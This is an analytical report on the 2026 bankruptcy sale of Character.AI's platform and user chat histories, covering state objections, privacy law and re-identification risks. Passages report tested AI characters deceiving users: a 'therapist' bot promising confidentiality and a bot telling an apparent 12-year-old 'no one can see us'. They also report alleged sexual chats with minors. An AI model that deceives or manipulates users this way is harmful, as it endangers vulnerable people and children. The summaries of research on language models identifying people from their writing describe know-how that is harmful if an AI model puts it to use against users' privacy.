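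In the filing against Smirks and Pangs, which the Oregon and California attorneys general have posted, the states claim that state law "bars the Debtor from selling Character.AI users' personal information". They say this applies particularly to chats users wrote as minors and chats containing sensitive data. They also argue that the platform cannot be transferred without the safeguards required by consumer protection and companion chatbot laws. Companion chatbot laws are recent state statutes on AI characters designed for continuing personal conversation.

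The states wanted Shannon to reject Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder and refuse its fee. At a minimum, they asked him to keep children's conversations and other sensitive information out of any sale. Jones reports that they also asked him to exclude the AI models trained on that data.

This was a much harder line than the states had taken five weeks earlier. Most of their nine conditions in October had assumed that a buyer would acquire and run the platform, and none had required any category of data to be excluded from the sale. By 20 November they had seen a signed contract that included none of their conditions. They may have concluded that no sale of the data could be lawful. But negotiators also commonly demand a complete ban when their aim is a settlement with strong limits, as in the RadioShack case, and the phrase "at a minimum" suggests that the states would consider such a settlement.

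### What the states say is in the records

The sale would cover the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). These numbers match the ones Kentucky took from company records as of March 2025. If they come from those records, they leave out 20 months of new accounts.

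Each chat is linked to the user's profile. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) adds that the data includes IP addresses, other metadata, and risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. Public accounts of the filing do not explain what the scores measure. If some concern suicide or self-harm, a score could hurt the user even if the buyer never read the conversation behind it.

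Linking records to a user's profile also makes it easier to argue that they meet the Bankruptcy Code's narrow definition of personally identifiable information, because the profile may contain a name or an email address.

The attorneys general say that in some of the chats, AI characters drew both children and adults into explicit sexual conversations. In others, users told characters posing as therapists and physicians about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*. No court has yet made findings on these claims.

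Some of the public evidence comes from researchers who tested the service. In one test by two consumer groups, a character posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," a line the states quoted in their October notice. Brinsa describes another exchange, from a filing in the case, in which a character presented as a 21-year-old man assured a tester pretending to be 12 that "no one can see us."

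Such tests are good evidence that the characters could behave this way, but they don't measure how many of the 21 million accounts contain similar conversations. The states do not seem to have published an estimate. They probably don't need one to argue that the company should protect the data, because even 1% of the accounts would be more than 200,000.

The number matters more for the demand to exclude sensitive information. RadioShack could delete a column of telephone numbers, but Character.AI has no field that marks conversations about suicide. To find them all, someone would have to run software over every user's private messages, and the software would make mistakes. Excluding every chat with a character presented as a therapist or doctor would be simpler, since the company can look up which character a user was talking to. But this would miss users who confided in other characters,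 such as a cartoon hero or an imaginary boyfriend.

### "We do not sell personal information"

The states also quote Character.AI's privacy policy, which says, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." That statement is the closest in the case to RadioShack's promise, and it gives the states a better argument than the transfer clause alone.

A lawyer for the company could argue that this promise, "we do not sell", means that the company does not trade in users' data as a business, and that the transfer clause covers the sale of the business itself. Courts often prefer a reading that gives effect to both parts of a document.

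The states can answer that Smirks and Pangs is paying cash and that its list of purchases explicitly includes the chats. An ordinary user who read both passages would probably think the company had promised not to sell the conversations. The transfer clause does not mention selling personal information, as the US Trustee pointed out in October.

In the 23andMe case, Walsh counted only the policy in force when the company filed, so under his approach it would matter whether the promise was still in Character.AI's policy on 12 October. If it was, Shannon would have to decide whether the sale is consistent with it. If the company had removed it by then, the states could use it only as evidence that the company had misled earlier users. Either way, the states' argument would be weaker than in RadioShack, where the policy promised never to sell customers' information and had no clause about a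 sale of the business.

Some of the states' public claims go too far. Oregon announced that whoever bought the chats would have no obligation to comply with users' requests to delete them. The contract imposes no such obligation, but a buyer running the platform would still have to obey general privacy laws, and many states, including Oregon, give residents a right to have a company delete their data. The states' stronger complaint is that nothing in the contract would stop the buyer from reselling the data or using it in new ways.

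### The auction

On 24 November, Shannon approved the bidder, Smirks and Pangs, making its offer the starting point for the auction the company had planned for 1 December. The approval did not settle whether Smirks and Pangs could buy the data.

Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid that the company valued at more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash part at $24.7 million, and the company did not specify in its announcement what made up the rest. A second bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, will have the right to buy the platform if the first deal does not close.

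The cash price was almost two and a half times the opening offer, so at least one other bidder probably pushed it up. Even if the whole cash payment were for the data, it would come to less than $1.20 per US account. The same calculation gives at most 39 cents per RadioShack file and about $23 per 23andMe customer. The real figure for Character.AI's data must be lower, because the buyer is also getting the brand, the app, the models and the accounts of users in other countries.

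Disney won its licence for $20 million, its opening offer. The states had warned in October that the bidding rules would shut out rivals who offered less than $21.7 million. The result is consistent with their warning, but it would have been the same if nobody else had wanted the licence.

The two deals together would bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than the company owes. Its creditors therefore have reason to oppose any condition that might lower the price or drive away the buyer.

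### The company's reply

Character.AI answered the states in its announcement without naming them. It wrote that the deal "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said that Smirks and Pangs is buying the platform to keep running it, and that the data will be transferred too so that people can keep using their accounts, characters and chat histories without interruption.

This is a reasonable description of the deal, as far as the list of assets shows. A data broker would have little use for the brand, the patents and 55 business contracts. Continuity also matters to users, because some have talked to the same character for years and could lose something they care about if the app reopened with every conversation gone. Walsh gave weight to continuity too when he found that customers would see little change after 23andMe's sale.

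The comparison with 23andMe is less helpful to Character.AI in other ways. 23andMe's co-founder created TTAM, which kept the staff, while Smirks and Pangs is new to the business and most of Character.AI's employees have left for Disney. TTAM also accepted specific privacy conditions, but the signed contract with Smirks and Pangs has none. Character.AI did write in its announcement that the buyer would maintain its "high safety and privacy standards". That is unlikely to reassure the states, some of which are investigating or suing Character.AI over its safety record.

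Continuity is also a poor reason to transfer the chats of people who have stopped using the app. A person who tried Character.AI for a month in 2023 and never returned gains nothing if a new owner receives those conversations. The company could leave them behind, or hold them separately and transfer them only if the person logs in and agrees, so anyone who wanted to keep talking to a character still could. Richards suggested something similar for 23andMe's customers. Neither the company nor Smirks and Pangs appears to have offered this. It would presumably make the data less valuable for training models, because most people who had left would never return to agree.

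### The exclusion of under-18 accounts

The company's most important concession in the announcement is that no accounts of users under 18, "or their associated data", will go to Smirks and Pangs. The November list of assets included users' accounts and chats, and at the end of that month the states were still describing minors' accounts as part of the sale. The exclusion therefore looks like a change in the deal, or at least in how the company explains it. The states' objection is the most likely cause, although the buyer may also have wanted to avoid the legal risk of holding children's data.

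Applying the exclusion to every account registered to a minor would remove about a tenth of the US accounts that the states counted. How much more it protects depends on what "under-18" means, which the announcement does not define.

One possible meaning is that the exclusion covers people who are under 18 now. The states asked for something different in their filing, which refers to chats "created when they were minors" and so would include conversations from people who have since turned 18. Everyone who was 14 or older in December 2022 is now an adult. A girl who was 15 when she talked to a "therapist" character in 2023 has turned 18, and on that first reading her account could go to the buyer with those conversations still in it. Many of the 2.1 million accounts registered to minors in March 2025 would also have moved into the adult group, because anyone who was 16 and a half then is over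 18 today.

Character.AI could fix much of this fairly easily. It holds birth dates, and if it also recorded when each message was sent, it could leave out every message from before a user's eighteenth birthday. A similarly mechanical rule made RadioShack's records easy to divide.

Such a rule would miss children who gave a false birth date and appear in the records as adults. In late 2025 the company began trying to identify users under 18, and it could exclude the accounts its checks have flagged, whatever birth date the user gave. But those checks would not have covered children who had already left the service. The chats might show that a user was at school, but again, the company could find such clues only by having software read everyone's messages.

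The announcement also leaves open what will happen to the excluded data. If Character.AI keeps it, a company with hardly any staff or money will be responsible for more than 2 million children's private conversations. It cannot destroy them all right away, because some may be evidence in lawsuits by families and states. Shannon could order the solution he approved for RadioShack, which had to destroy such records once the litigation no longer required them.

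The company's assurance covers what will be transferred to Smirks and Pangs but does not mention Immersive Holdings, the backup bidder. If the first deal fell through, the states would need to know whether Immersive Holdings had agreed to the same exclusion.

### What remains in dispute

| What the states asked for in November | Position on 6 December |
|---|---|
| Rejection of Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, and of its $350,000 fee | Shannon approved the bidder on 24 November. It then won, so it has no claim to the fee unless another buyer replaces it |
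| Minors' conversations kept out of the sale | Partly met. The company says it will leave out under-18 accounts but has not defined them |
| Other sensitive information kept out | Not met. Adults' chat histories would go to the buyer |
| Models trained on that information kept out | Not met. The buyer would get the AI models |
| Legally required safeguards for the platform | A general statement of commitment, with no specific terms announced |

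Two of the October conditions also remain unresolved. The states wanted all users to have a chance to delete their data before any sale, and they wanted limits on training models with chats. The announcement of 2 December does not mention either. The company expects to close the sale on about 31 December, so it still has time to write to users about how to delete their accounts. 23andMe's customers had less than four weeks between the company's notices and the earliest date the sale could close, though many had already heard about the bankruptcy from the news.

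Lucy Thomson, the consumer privacy ombudsman, does not appear to have published a report by 6 December. She had only 19 days between her appointment and the first day of the hearing, and the terms of the deal changed during that time. She may still file a report or give her advice in court. Her remit allows her to comment on how to define a minor's account, whether to transfer former users' chats, and what the buyer should promise.

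### The hearing on 7 and 8 December

The sale hearing has moved from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December. Shannon must decide whether the privacy policy allowed the sale. If he agrees with the company that it did, he could still follow Walsh and hold that the sale must comply with state law. If he finds that the policy prohibited it, he must decide whether the states have shown that the sale would break other laws.

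Shannon could leave that question open in the RadioShack case because of the settlement. This time the states were still opposing the sale after the auction, so he may have to answer it unless they settle first.

A settlement would probably suit everyone better than a ruling. The states risk a decision that lets bankrupt companies sell chat histories under an ordinary transfer clause. Smirks and Pangs risks losing the data or waiting months for an appeal, and Character.AI has said it cannot afford a much longer process. There is still time to settle, since the RadioShack mediation took only about three days. The obvious terms would be a clear definition of minors' data, a promise to follow the existing privacy policy, limits on resale and a chance for users to delete their chats first.

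If there is no settlement, Shannon could approve the deal as written, approve it with conditions, or postpone the decision until Thomson has given full advice. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale of the data and models until it knows how the company built the models and whether it had the right to use the data. The creditors might lose the buyer if the sale is paused, because the contract has a closing deadline of 31 December. Conditions might also drive the buyer away, because the contract rules out obligations that the buyer has not accepted. But Smirks and Pangs raised its cash offer by $14.7 million at the auction, so it may want the platform enough to accept some privacy terms.

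Shannon must also rule on Disney's licence and the states' separate objection to it. He could approve the licence and delay the sale of the chats, as the two deals involve different buyers and assets. The creditors would then receive Disney's money while the dispute over the chats continued, which would ease the pressure on the company to finish everything by the end of the year.

If the judge approves the sale to Smirks and Pangs over the states' objections, the states will have about three weeks before the planned closing to ask for a stay, which California failed to get in the 23andMe case. After the closing, no court could reverse the disclosure of chats the buyer had already read.

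## Which state laws can stop a sale

Some of the laws the states rely on do not apply when data is transferred along with a business, and others protect only children or depend on a particular promise. The attorneys general were therefore too broad when they told Judge Shannon in their November objection that state law "bars" Character.AI from selling its users' personal information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also too broad in calling the company's conduct "illegal under federal and California law", as Constantin reported.

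States can now use many more laws than they could against RadioShack in 2015, when they relied mainly on general bans on deceiving consumers. California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law (one that gives residents rights over most kinds of personal data) in 2018, and 19 states had one by March 2025. When Texas asked for an ombudsman in the 23andMe case that spring, it warned that the sale might violate three Texas laws, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Sale of 23andMe’s Genetic Data*. Laws on companion chatbots began to take effect late in 2025.

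| Type of law | What it forbids | Does it apply when a bankrupt company sells its business? |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on deceptive practices | Misleading consumers, for example by breaking a promise not to sell their data | Yes, but the states must point to a misleading statement |
| Genetic privacy statutes | Transferring or disclosing DNA data without separate consent | Often, though Walsh allowed a transfer through a subsidiary |
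| Comprehensive privacy laws | Selling data after a consumer opts out; in many states, using sensitive data without consent | Usually not, because the definition of "sale" excludes such transfers |
| Federal children's privacy rule | Disclosing data from children under 13 without a parent's consent | Unsettled. It has no exception for these sales, but the buyer may count as the service's new operator |
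| Companion-chatbot laws | Running a chatbot without certain safeguards | They bind the buyer once it runs the service, but do not restrict the sale |

The genetic privacy laws came closest to stopping a sale because they require consent for a transfer, whatever the parties call the deal. No state seems to have passed a similar law for chatbot conversations.

### What the company told its users

State laws against deceptive practices generally make no exception for bankrupt companies. Walsh limited section 363(b)(1) to the formal privacy policy, but these state laws cover more, because courts applying them usually consider the overall impression a company gave ordinary consumers. The states could therefore rely on a "therapist" character's promise of confidentiality. Character.AI would answer that the app warns users to treat everything a character says as fiction, which is a fair defense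 when the user is an adult but a weaker one when the user is a distressed 13-year-old.

The privacy policy's line, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", is better evidence because the company wrote it. The wording probably comes from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which defines a sale as a transfer of personal information to a third party "for monetary or other valuable consideration" and makes companies disclose whether they sell data. Character.AI could argue that "sell" means the same in its policy as in the Act, whose definition of a sale excludes transfers in a bankruptcy.

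Until December 2022, 23andMe's privacy notice for Californians similarly stated in bold, "we do not sell your Personal Information". Judge Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri suggested in his opinion that later wording in the notice, about a right to opt out of sales, might refer to website cookies and other tracking technologies rather than a sale like the one before him.

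A privacy lawyer would probably read Character.AI's line the same way, but few users would know that "sell" had a special meaning. The states have the better argument, at least for people who joined while that line was in the policy. Their argument would not necessarily stop the whole sale, because a judge could instead require notice or consent for the users the company had misled.

### When a sale is not legally a "sale"

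California's summary of the objection also cites the Consumer Privacy Act, according to Bot Mutiny. The Act lets Californians tell a company not to sell their personal information. A company that knows someone is under 16 must get consent before selling their data, from a parent if the child is under 13 and otherwise from the child. But the Act doesn't count it as a sale when a company transfers information "as an asset that is part of a merger, acquisition, bankruptcy, or other transaction" in which the buyer takes control of all or part of the business.

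If a 15-year-old in Fresno gave her true age when she signed up, Character.AI could not sell her chats to an advertising firm unless she agreed. But under the Act, it could include the same chats in a sale of the whole platform without asking her. The company's decision to leave out under-18 accounts gives her more protection than the Act would.

The buyer is "acquiring Character.ai to continue operating the platform", according to the post *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. This matters because a buyer who takes over the app easily fits the exception. A data broker who bought only the chat database might not, because it is doubtful that a database alone is a part of the business that someone can control. If Smirks and Pangs closed the app soon after the sale and kept the chats, California could argue that the exception never applied.

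Maryland has one of the strictest privacy laws in the country. Its Online Data Privacy Act, which has applied to companies' handling of data since April 2026, bans the sale of sensitive data even if the consumer consents. It also bans selling the data of anyone the company knew or should have known was under 18. Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, joined the objection and said that "no Marylanders' privacy, especially our children's, should be for sale", Giella reported.

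Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data would not stop Character.AI from transferring chats, or risk scores based on them, in bankruptcy, because the state's definition of a sale has a bankruptcy exception much like California's. Maryland treats personal data as sensitive if a company uses it to identify someone's mental health status. Suppose a 24-year-old in Baltimore told a "therapist" character in May 2026 that she was thinking of harming herself. If Character.AI gave her a risk score based on that chat, the score would probably qualify as sensitive. The chat itself might not qualify if the company only stored it.

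But Maryland's law gives the states another argument. A company may not collect, process or share sensitive data unless this is "strictly necessary to provide or maintain a specific product or service" that the consumer requested. That rule applies whether or not the transfer counts as a "sale". If the woman in Baltimore still uses the app, Character.AI can argue that the new owner needs her chats to keep providing the service to her. If she stopped using it in June, it is hard to see why the transfer is necessary. The law is new, and no court appears to have decided whether this rule limits the sale of a business.

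Most comprehensive privacy laws have a similar exception for business transfers, as Richards noted in the 23andMe case. Without these exceptions, a company with a million customers could hardly merge with another, and customers who wanted the service to continue might lose it because others had not answered an email. But legislators seem to have had ordinary customer records in mind, and the exceptions do not distinguish a delivery address from a conversation about suicide.

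### What the buyer would still have to do

Under the California exception, the buyer must use the information consistently with the Act. It must give users prominent notice before using or sharing the data in a way that is materially inconsistent with what the old company promised when it collected the data. The exception does not authorise retroactive changes to a privacy policy that would break California's law on unfair and deceptive practices. Since January 2025, buyers have also had to honour opt-outs that Californians sent to the old company, even if the sale contract does not require it.

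These duties would matter if, for example, Smirks and Pangs began choosing advertisements based on people's old chats. If Character.AI told users when it collected their chats that it would not share them for advertising, the new owner would probably have to notify Californians before doing this. It would not always need their consent, so it could sometimes use the chats of people who ignored the notice.

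Enforcement is another weakness. Californians can sue under the Act only over certain data breaches, and must leave other violations to the attorney general and the state's privacy agency. People in states without a comprehensive law would have fewer such rights. A promise in the sale order would protect users in every state, and the states could ask Shannon to enforce it.

### Data from children under 13

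Federal law is stricter about younger children. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 and the FTC's rule implementing it require an online service to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects, uses or discloses personal information from a child under 13. The rule applies to services directed to children and to any other service whose operator actually knows that a user is under 13. Although it is not a state law, state attorneys general can enforce it in federal court.

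The FTC amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Two of them affect a sale like this one:

- A company must get separate parental consent before it discloses a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC explained that disclosures for payment, or "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies", are not integral.
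- A company must have a written policy on how long it keeps children's data, and it may not keep the data indefinitely.

The rule has no exception for bankruptcy or the sale of a business. If Smirks and Pangs is a third party, Character.AI would need parents' separate consent to transfer the data, because the buyer is paying for it. Character.AI could argue that the buyer will run the service and is therefore the new operator, not a third party. This argument is reasonable for a child whose parents agreed to the service and want it to continue.

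There may be few such children. Character.AI's terms did not allow Americans under 13 to have accounts, and Kentucky alleges that the company failed to obtain verifiable parental consent for those who joined anyway, as Jones notes. If Kentucky is right, the company broke the rule when it collected the data, and a change of owner would not undo the violation. A buyer who knowingly kept the records could also be breaking the rule.

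The company's exclusion of under-18 accounts considerably weakens this argument. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, so anyone who was 12 or younger then is no older than 17 today. The exclusion therefore covers everyone who used the service before turning 13, whether "under-18" refers to a user's age now or when they wrote the messages.

That reasoning fails for children who gave a false birth date, and the rule may not help them either. A general-audience service does not have to investigate users' ages, and Character.AI could say it had no actual knowledge that a user who claimed to be 20 was a child. The states could answer that the service was at least partly directed to children. The FTC considers a service's subject matter and its use of animated characters, among other factors, and many Character.AI characters came from children's cartoons. If a court agreed with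 the states, the company could not rely so easily on its ignorance of a child's age.

The federal rule doesn't cover teenagers from 13 to 17. Several state privacy laws restrict the sale of their data, but they usually make the same exception for business transfers. In this sale, teenagers' main protection is the company's promise to leave their accounts out.

### What companion-chatbot laws require of a new owner

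The states separately argue, in a passage Hong quotes, that "the platform itself cannot be transferred without the safeguards" that consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws require.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They may offer a chatbot only if they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and to take a break. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for these users or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000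 per violation.

New York's AI companion law has applied since November 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and to regularly remind users of any age that the companion is not human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Both laws regulate whoever runs the chatbot, and neither restricts a change of owner. A platform that violates them could still be sold, but the buyer would have to fix the violations before operating it. The states' claim that the platform "cannot be transferred" therefore goes further than either law.

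A narrower version of the argument is convincing. A judge who approves the sale of a running service might reasonably want evidence that the buyer can run it lawfully from the first day. A crisis protocol needs people to maintain it, and most of Character.AI's staff have left. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the contract required Smirks and Pangs to hire only one employee, Character.AI's top lawyer. The states also complain that the company told bidders, but not the court, about safety failures and possible legal trouble. Without that information, Shannon cannot easily judge what the buyer would need to fix.

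Bot Mutiny reports that California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut have chatbot safety laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. California's SB 243 and New York's existing law are already in force, so the list presumably refers to newer laws in those two states. If the sale closes on about 31 December as planned, the buyer will have to comply almost immediately. The new laws cannot make a sale on 31 December illegal, but they are a good reason to ask the buyer for a compliance plan before then.

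The laws already in force do not require everything the states want. SB 243 requires break reminders for minors but does not ban open-ended chats with them. Under SB 243 alone, a new owner with the required safeguards could drop Character.AI's voluntary restriction and let 15-year-olds resume unlimited conversations. To prevent this, the states would need another law or a condition in the sale order.

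Chatbot laws may also face a federal challenge. JD Supra's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot* notes that a presidential executive order is meant to preempt "onerous" state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but it could lead to lawsuits against laws written for AI. Older laws are safer. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, Kentucky sued Character.AI under the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act and other general state laws, which apply to many kinds of business.

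### How far a "free and clear" sale can override state law

Section 363(f) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a debtor sell property free of "any interest in such property" if the sale meets any one of five conditions, for example if the interest's holder consents or could be made to accept money instead. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Shannon, reads "interest" broadly. In 2003 it allowed American Airlines to buy the assets of Trans World Airlines free of employees' discrimination claims and of travel vouchers that Trans World had promised to flight attendants.

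A free and clear order does much less to protect the buyer from regulation. Someone who buys a factory this way avoids the old owner's debts but still has to obey pollution limits. Similarly, Smirks and Pangs could escape liability for a 2024 chat and still have to follow SB 243 in 2027.

The answer is less clear for data that the old company collected illegally. A free and clear order might end the buyer's responsibility for the illegal collection. But the buyer would still be storing the data and perhaps using it, which looks more like new conduct of its own. The contract's clause on "user interactions" before closing does not clearly settle whether the buyer would be liable. Shannon could avoid the problem by ordering Character.AI to leave out of the sale any data it had no right to collect.

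Another federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 959(b), requires a debtor that keeps running its business to "manage and operate" its property "according to the requirements of the valid laws of the State" where the property is located. Bankruptcy therefore does not excuse Character.AI from SB 243 while the app is running. The Supreme Court cited this section in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), where it held that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon a site with leaking toxic waste in violation of state safety laws.

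It is less clear that selling a business counts as managing and operating it, and courts have disagreed about whether the duty covers a debtor that is only liquidating its assets. It is also unclear where a chat is "situated" if the company is in California, the user is in Kentucky and the server is somewhere else. The duty falls on the debtor, so it stops applying to the platform when the buyer takes over. The states raised section 959(b) against 23andMe too, but Walsh approved that sale.

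Walsh concluded that ordinary state limits on transferring property still apply in bankruptcy. He noted that the Code expressly overrides state law in two situations: state limits on transfers cannot keep a debtor's property out of the estate, and a law cannot take property from a debtor because the debtor is insolvent or bankrupt. A state might therefore have trouble enforcing a ban on selling chats that applied only to bankrupt companies, but not a privacy law that applies to healthy and bankrupt companies alike.

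Walsh relied partly on *In re Schauer*, a 1987 Eighth Circuit decision that prevented a trustee from selling a farm cooperative's certificates without its board's consent. That decision bound him in Missouri but does not bind Shannon in Delaware. He also cited *Board of Trade v. Johnson*, a 1924 Supreme Court decision about selling a seat on a commodities exchange. That decision does bind Shannon, but it concerned the exchange's own rules rather than a privacy statute, and Walsh called the opinion "dense".

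### The company's best argument and the states' best reply

Character.AI's best argument is that legislators foresaw this kind of sale and chose to allow it. California and Maryland both included bankruptcy in their exceptions, and in 2005 Congress put conditions on the sale of customer data instead of banning it. The company can also argue that the new owner must obey the same privacy laws, and that requiring consent might drive the buyer away and leave current users without the service.

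The states' best reply is that an exception in one law does not permit the transfer under another. Maryland's exception removes the transfer from the ban on sales, but not from the separate limit on sharing sensitive data. California's exception expressly preserves the law on deceptive practices, and Character.AI had told users that it did not sell their information for money. The exception also rests on the assumption that the buyer will use the data lawfully, and the states can fairly ask why Shannon should rely on it when the signed contract contains no privacy promises by the buyer.

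The company has the better case for selling the data of adults who joined after the policy included the transfer clause and who still use the app. Its case is weaker for people who left long ago, particularly if they joined under stricter terms or discussed their mental health. The states are probably right that the company cannot sell data it collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The company now says it will not transfer accounts it knows belong to children under 13.

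These differences make it hard to defend a complete ban on selling users' personal information. The states also appear to have to prove that the sale would break the law. To do so for former users, they would need to show which version of the policy each group accepted and what it promised.

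## What companion chats reveal that purchase records and genomes do not

RadioShack's database showed what its customers had bought, and 23andMe's held genetic data that a laboratory can use to estimate a person's risk of disease. Character.AI's database holds what people wrote to an AI companion, often believing that nobody else would read it.

### What a chat history contains

Users talk to the same character for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). At the US Trustee's average of two hours a day, a user spends about 360 hours on the service in six months. Weekly 50-minute therapy sessions would take more than eight years to add up to that. Some of the time is presumably spent browsing, but heavy users' records must still be very long.

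In the Consumer Federation of America's November letter to Judge Shannon, Ben Winters listed what the chats likely contain: family conflicts, medical conditions, sexual orientation, religious and political views, money worries and trouble at work. People reveal these things in a "conversational, unguarded manner", he wrote in a passage that Rijo quotes. The company also holds any voice recordings, photos and videos they uploaded. Winters gave no figures, so we can't tell from the letter how common each kind of disclosure is.

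Character.AI's characters invited many of the personal disclosures in its chats. Harrison Dupré reports that they acted as friends, therapists and romantic partners to many underage users. The Kentucky Attorney General's Office alleges in its complaint that children chatted about violence, sexual assault and self-harm without their parents' knowledge.

A chat history also contains information about people who never used the app. Someone who asks a character for advice about her marriage may describe her husband's drinking, her sister's abortion and what her boss said in the lift. These people never agreed to Character.AI's privacy policy, have no account to delete, and probably don't know the record exists.

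The risk scores are different because users did not write them and may not know they exist. Giella notes that earlier this year the company announced stronger monitoring of conversations and help for users who mention suicide. If the scores come from that kind of monitoring, a measure meant to protect users has also created a list of those who seemed most at risk.

Much of the text in companion chats is fiction. A user who writes that he has poisoned his business partner may be acting out a murder mystery. A person reading the whole conversation would realise this, but software searching millions of chats for signs of violence might not. A buyer could therefore harm someone by mistaking fiction for fact, a problem that rarely arises with purchase records.

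### How much people disclose

The most direct evidence comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao, Hancock and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and analysed 4,363 chat sessions that 244 of them donated. The sessions contained 413,509 messages, an average of nearly 1,700 per donor.

People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship. This use was associated with lower well-being, especially among people who used the chatbots intensively, disclosed a lot about themselves and had little support from other people. The study doesn't establish whether the chatbots made people unhappy or unhappy people sought them out. Either way, the longest and frankest histories in a data sale would probably belong disproportionately to people who are already struggling. Participants chose whether to donate their chats, and people would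 be less likely to share chats they were ashamed of, so the full database may be more intimate than the sample.

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that 72% had tried an AI companion. About a third of those users had discussed a serious matter with a companion instead of a person, and about a quarter had shared personal information such as their real name, their location or a secret. The survey covered companions of all kinds, not only Character.AI.

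Most of the teenagers said they had not given a companion personal information. But they were probably thinking of names and addresses, and a person can be easy to identify without either.

### Why deleting fields does not work

The RadioShack settlement worked by deleting fields from customer records, and Character.AI can delete its email address field just as easily. Removing personal details from the messages is harder, because a single sentence can contain a person's job, home, family and worst secret.

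In an invented example, a woman writes to a "therapist" character: "I'm the only pharmacist on the island, so everyone at the counter knows my brother's trial starts Monday. I've been taking pills from the returns bin." Character.AI deletes her name, email address and birth date before selling the chat. Any islander who read the message would still know who wrote it. A stranger could probably identify her by comparing a register of pharmacists with the court's calendar, and would then know she had been stealing drugs.

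Software that removes names and telephone numbers would not change her message, which contains neither. A more aggressive program could delete "pharmacist", "island", "brother" and "trial", but she may have mentioned the ferry timetable in March and her degree in April. Someone could identify her by combining such details, even if each is harmless alone. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that many people don't realise how easily detailed chats over several months can identify them.

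The company could go further and replace each conversation with a list of topics. That would protect the pharmacist fairly well, but it would also make the history useless to her, because the character could no longer continue their earlier conversations.

Purchase records can identify people without names too. *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (de Montjoye et al., 2015) studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people and found that knowing the shop and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of them. RadioShack's buyer received the store number, date and time of each sale, so removing the names would not have made that list anonymous. Purchase records differ from chats in what a stranger learns after identifying someone. RadioShack's list would show, for example, that a man in Tulsa had bought a soldering iron.

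### How well language models identify people from their writing

Until recently, a detective would have needed hours to work out who the pharmacist was, which is too long to spend on most people. Language models can now do this work with little human effort.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested how well models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three was right about 95% of the time. It cost roughly a hundredth as much as human investigators. In one example, a writer complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and the model infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. Current models are much more capable than the 2023 models used in the experiment.

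*Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find someone's name, which is harder than inferring their city. One test tried to match users of the technology forum Hacker News to their LinkedIn profiles. So that they could check the answers, the researchers chose users who had linked the two accounts themselves, and hid those links from the model. The model extracted identifying details from a user's posts, searched for profiles with similar details, then compared the best candidates more carefully. Across the study's tests, the method found up to 68% of the people it was looking for, with nine out of ten of its matches correct. The best older method, which did not use language models, found almost nobody at that level of accuracy.

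Forum posts are public, and their writers may be less guarded about their careers than a Character.AI user would be. A closer comparison is a set of interviews that an AI system conducted with scientists about their work. Anthropic published the transcripts without the scientists' names. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li used ordinary language models with web search to link 6 of 24 interviews to particular scientific papers, which in some cases identified the person interviewed.

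Scientists are easy to identify because their work is online under their own names. A stranger would find it much harder to identify a 19-year-old with no public profile, though a former classmate might not. Role-play would also mislead a model, which might search for a real person matching a fictional pharmacist. But Li had only one interview per person, and Character.AI may have thousands of messages per user.

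Smirks and Pangs would not need any of these methods, because the account data it is buying includes email addresses. But if it later resold the chats as "anonymised" text, or if hackers stole them in that form, others could use these methods to identify users, so removing the account details would give little protection. A ban on resale would protect users much better than a promise to remove names first.

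### Whether chats fit the Bankruptcy Code's definition

The Bankruptcy Code's special protection covers only "personally identifiable information", as section 101(41A) defined it in 2005. Part of a chat record clearly meets the definition, but the most sensitive part may not.

| Part of the record | Does it fit the definition? |
|---|---|
| Email address given at sign-up | Yes |
| Birth date linked to that address | Yes |
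| A message that gives the user's job and town, linked to that address | Probably, if disclosing it would identify the user |
| "I can't stop crying", linked to that address | Doubtful, because the words identify nobody |
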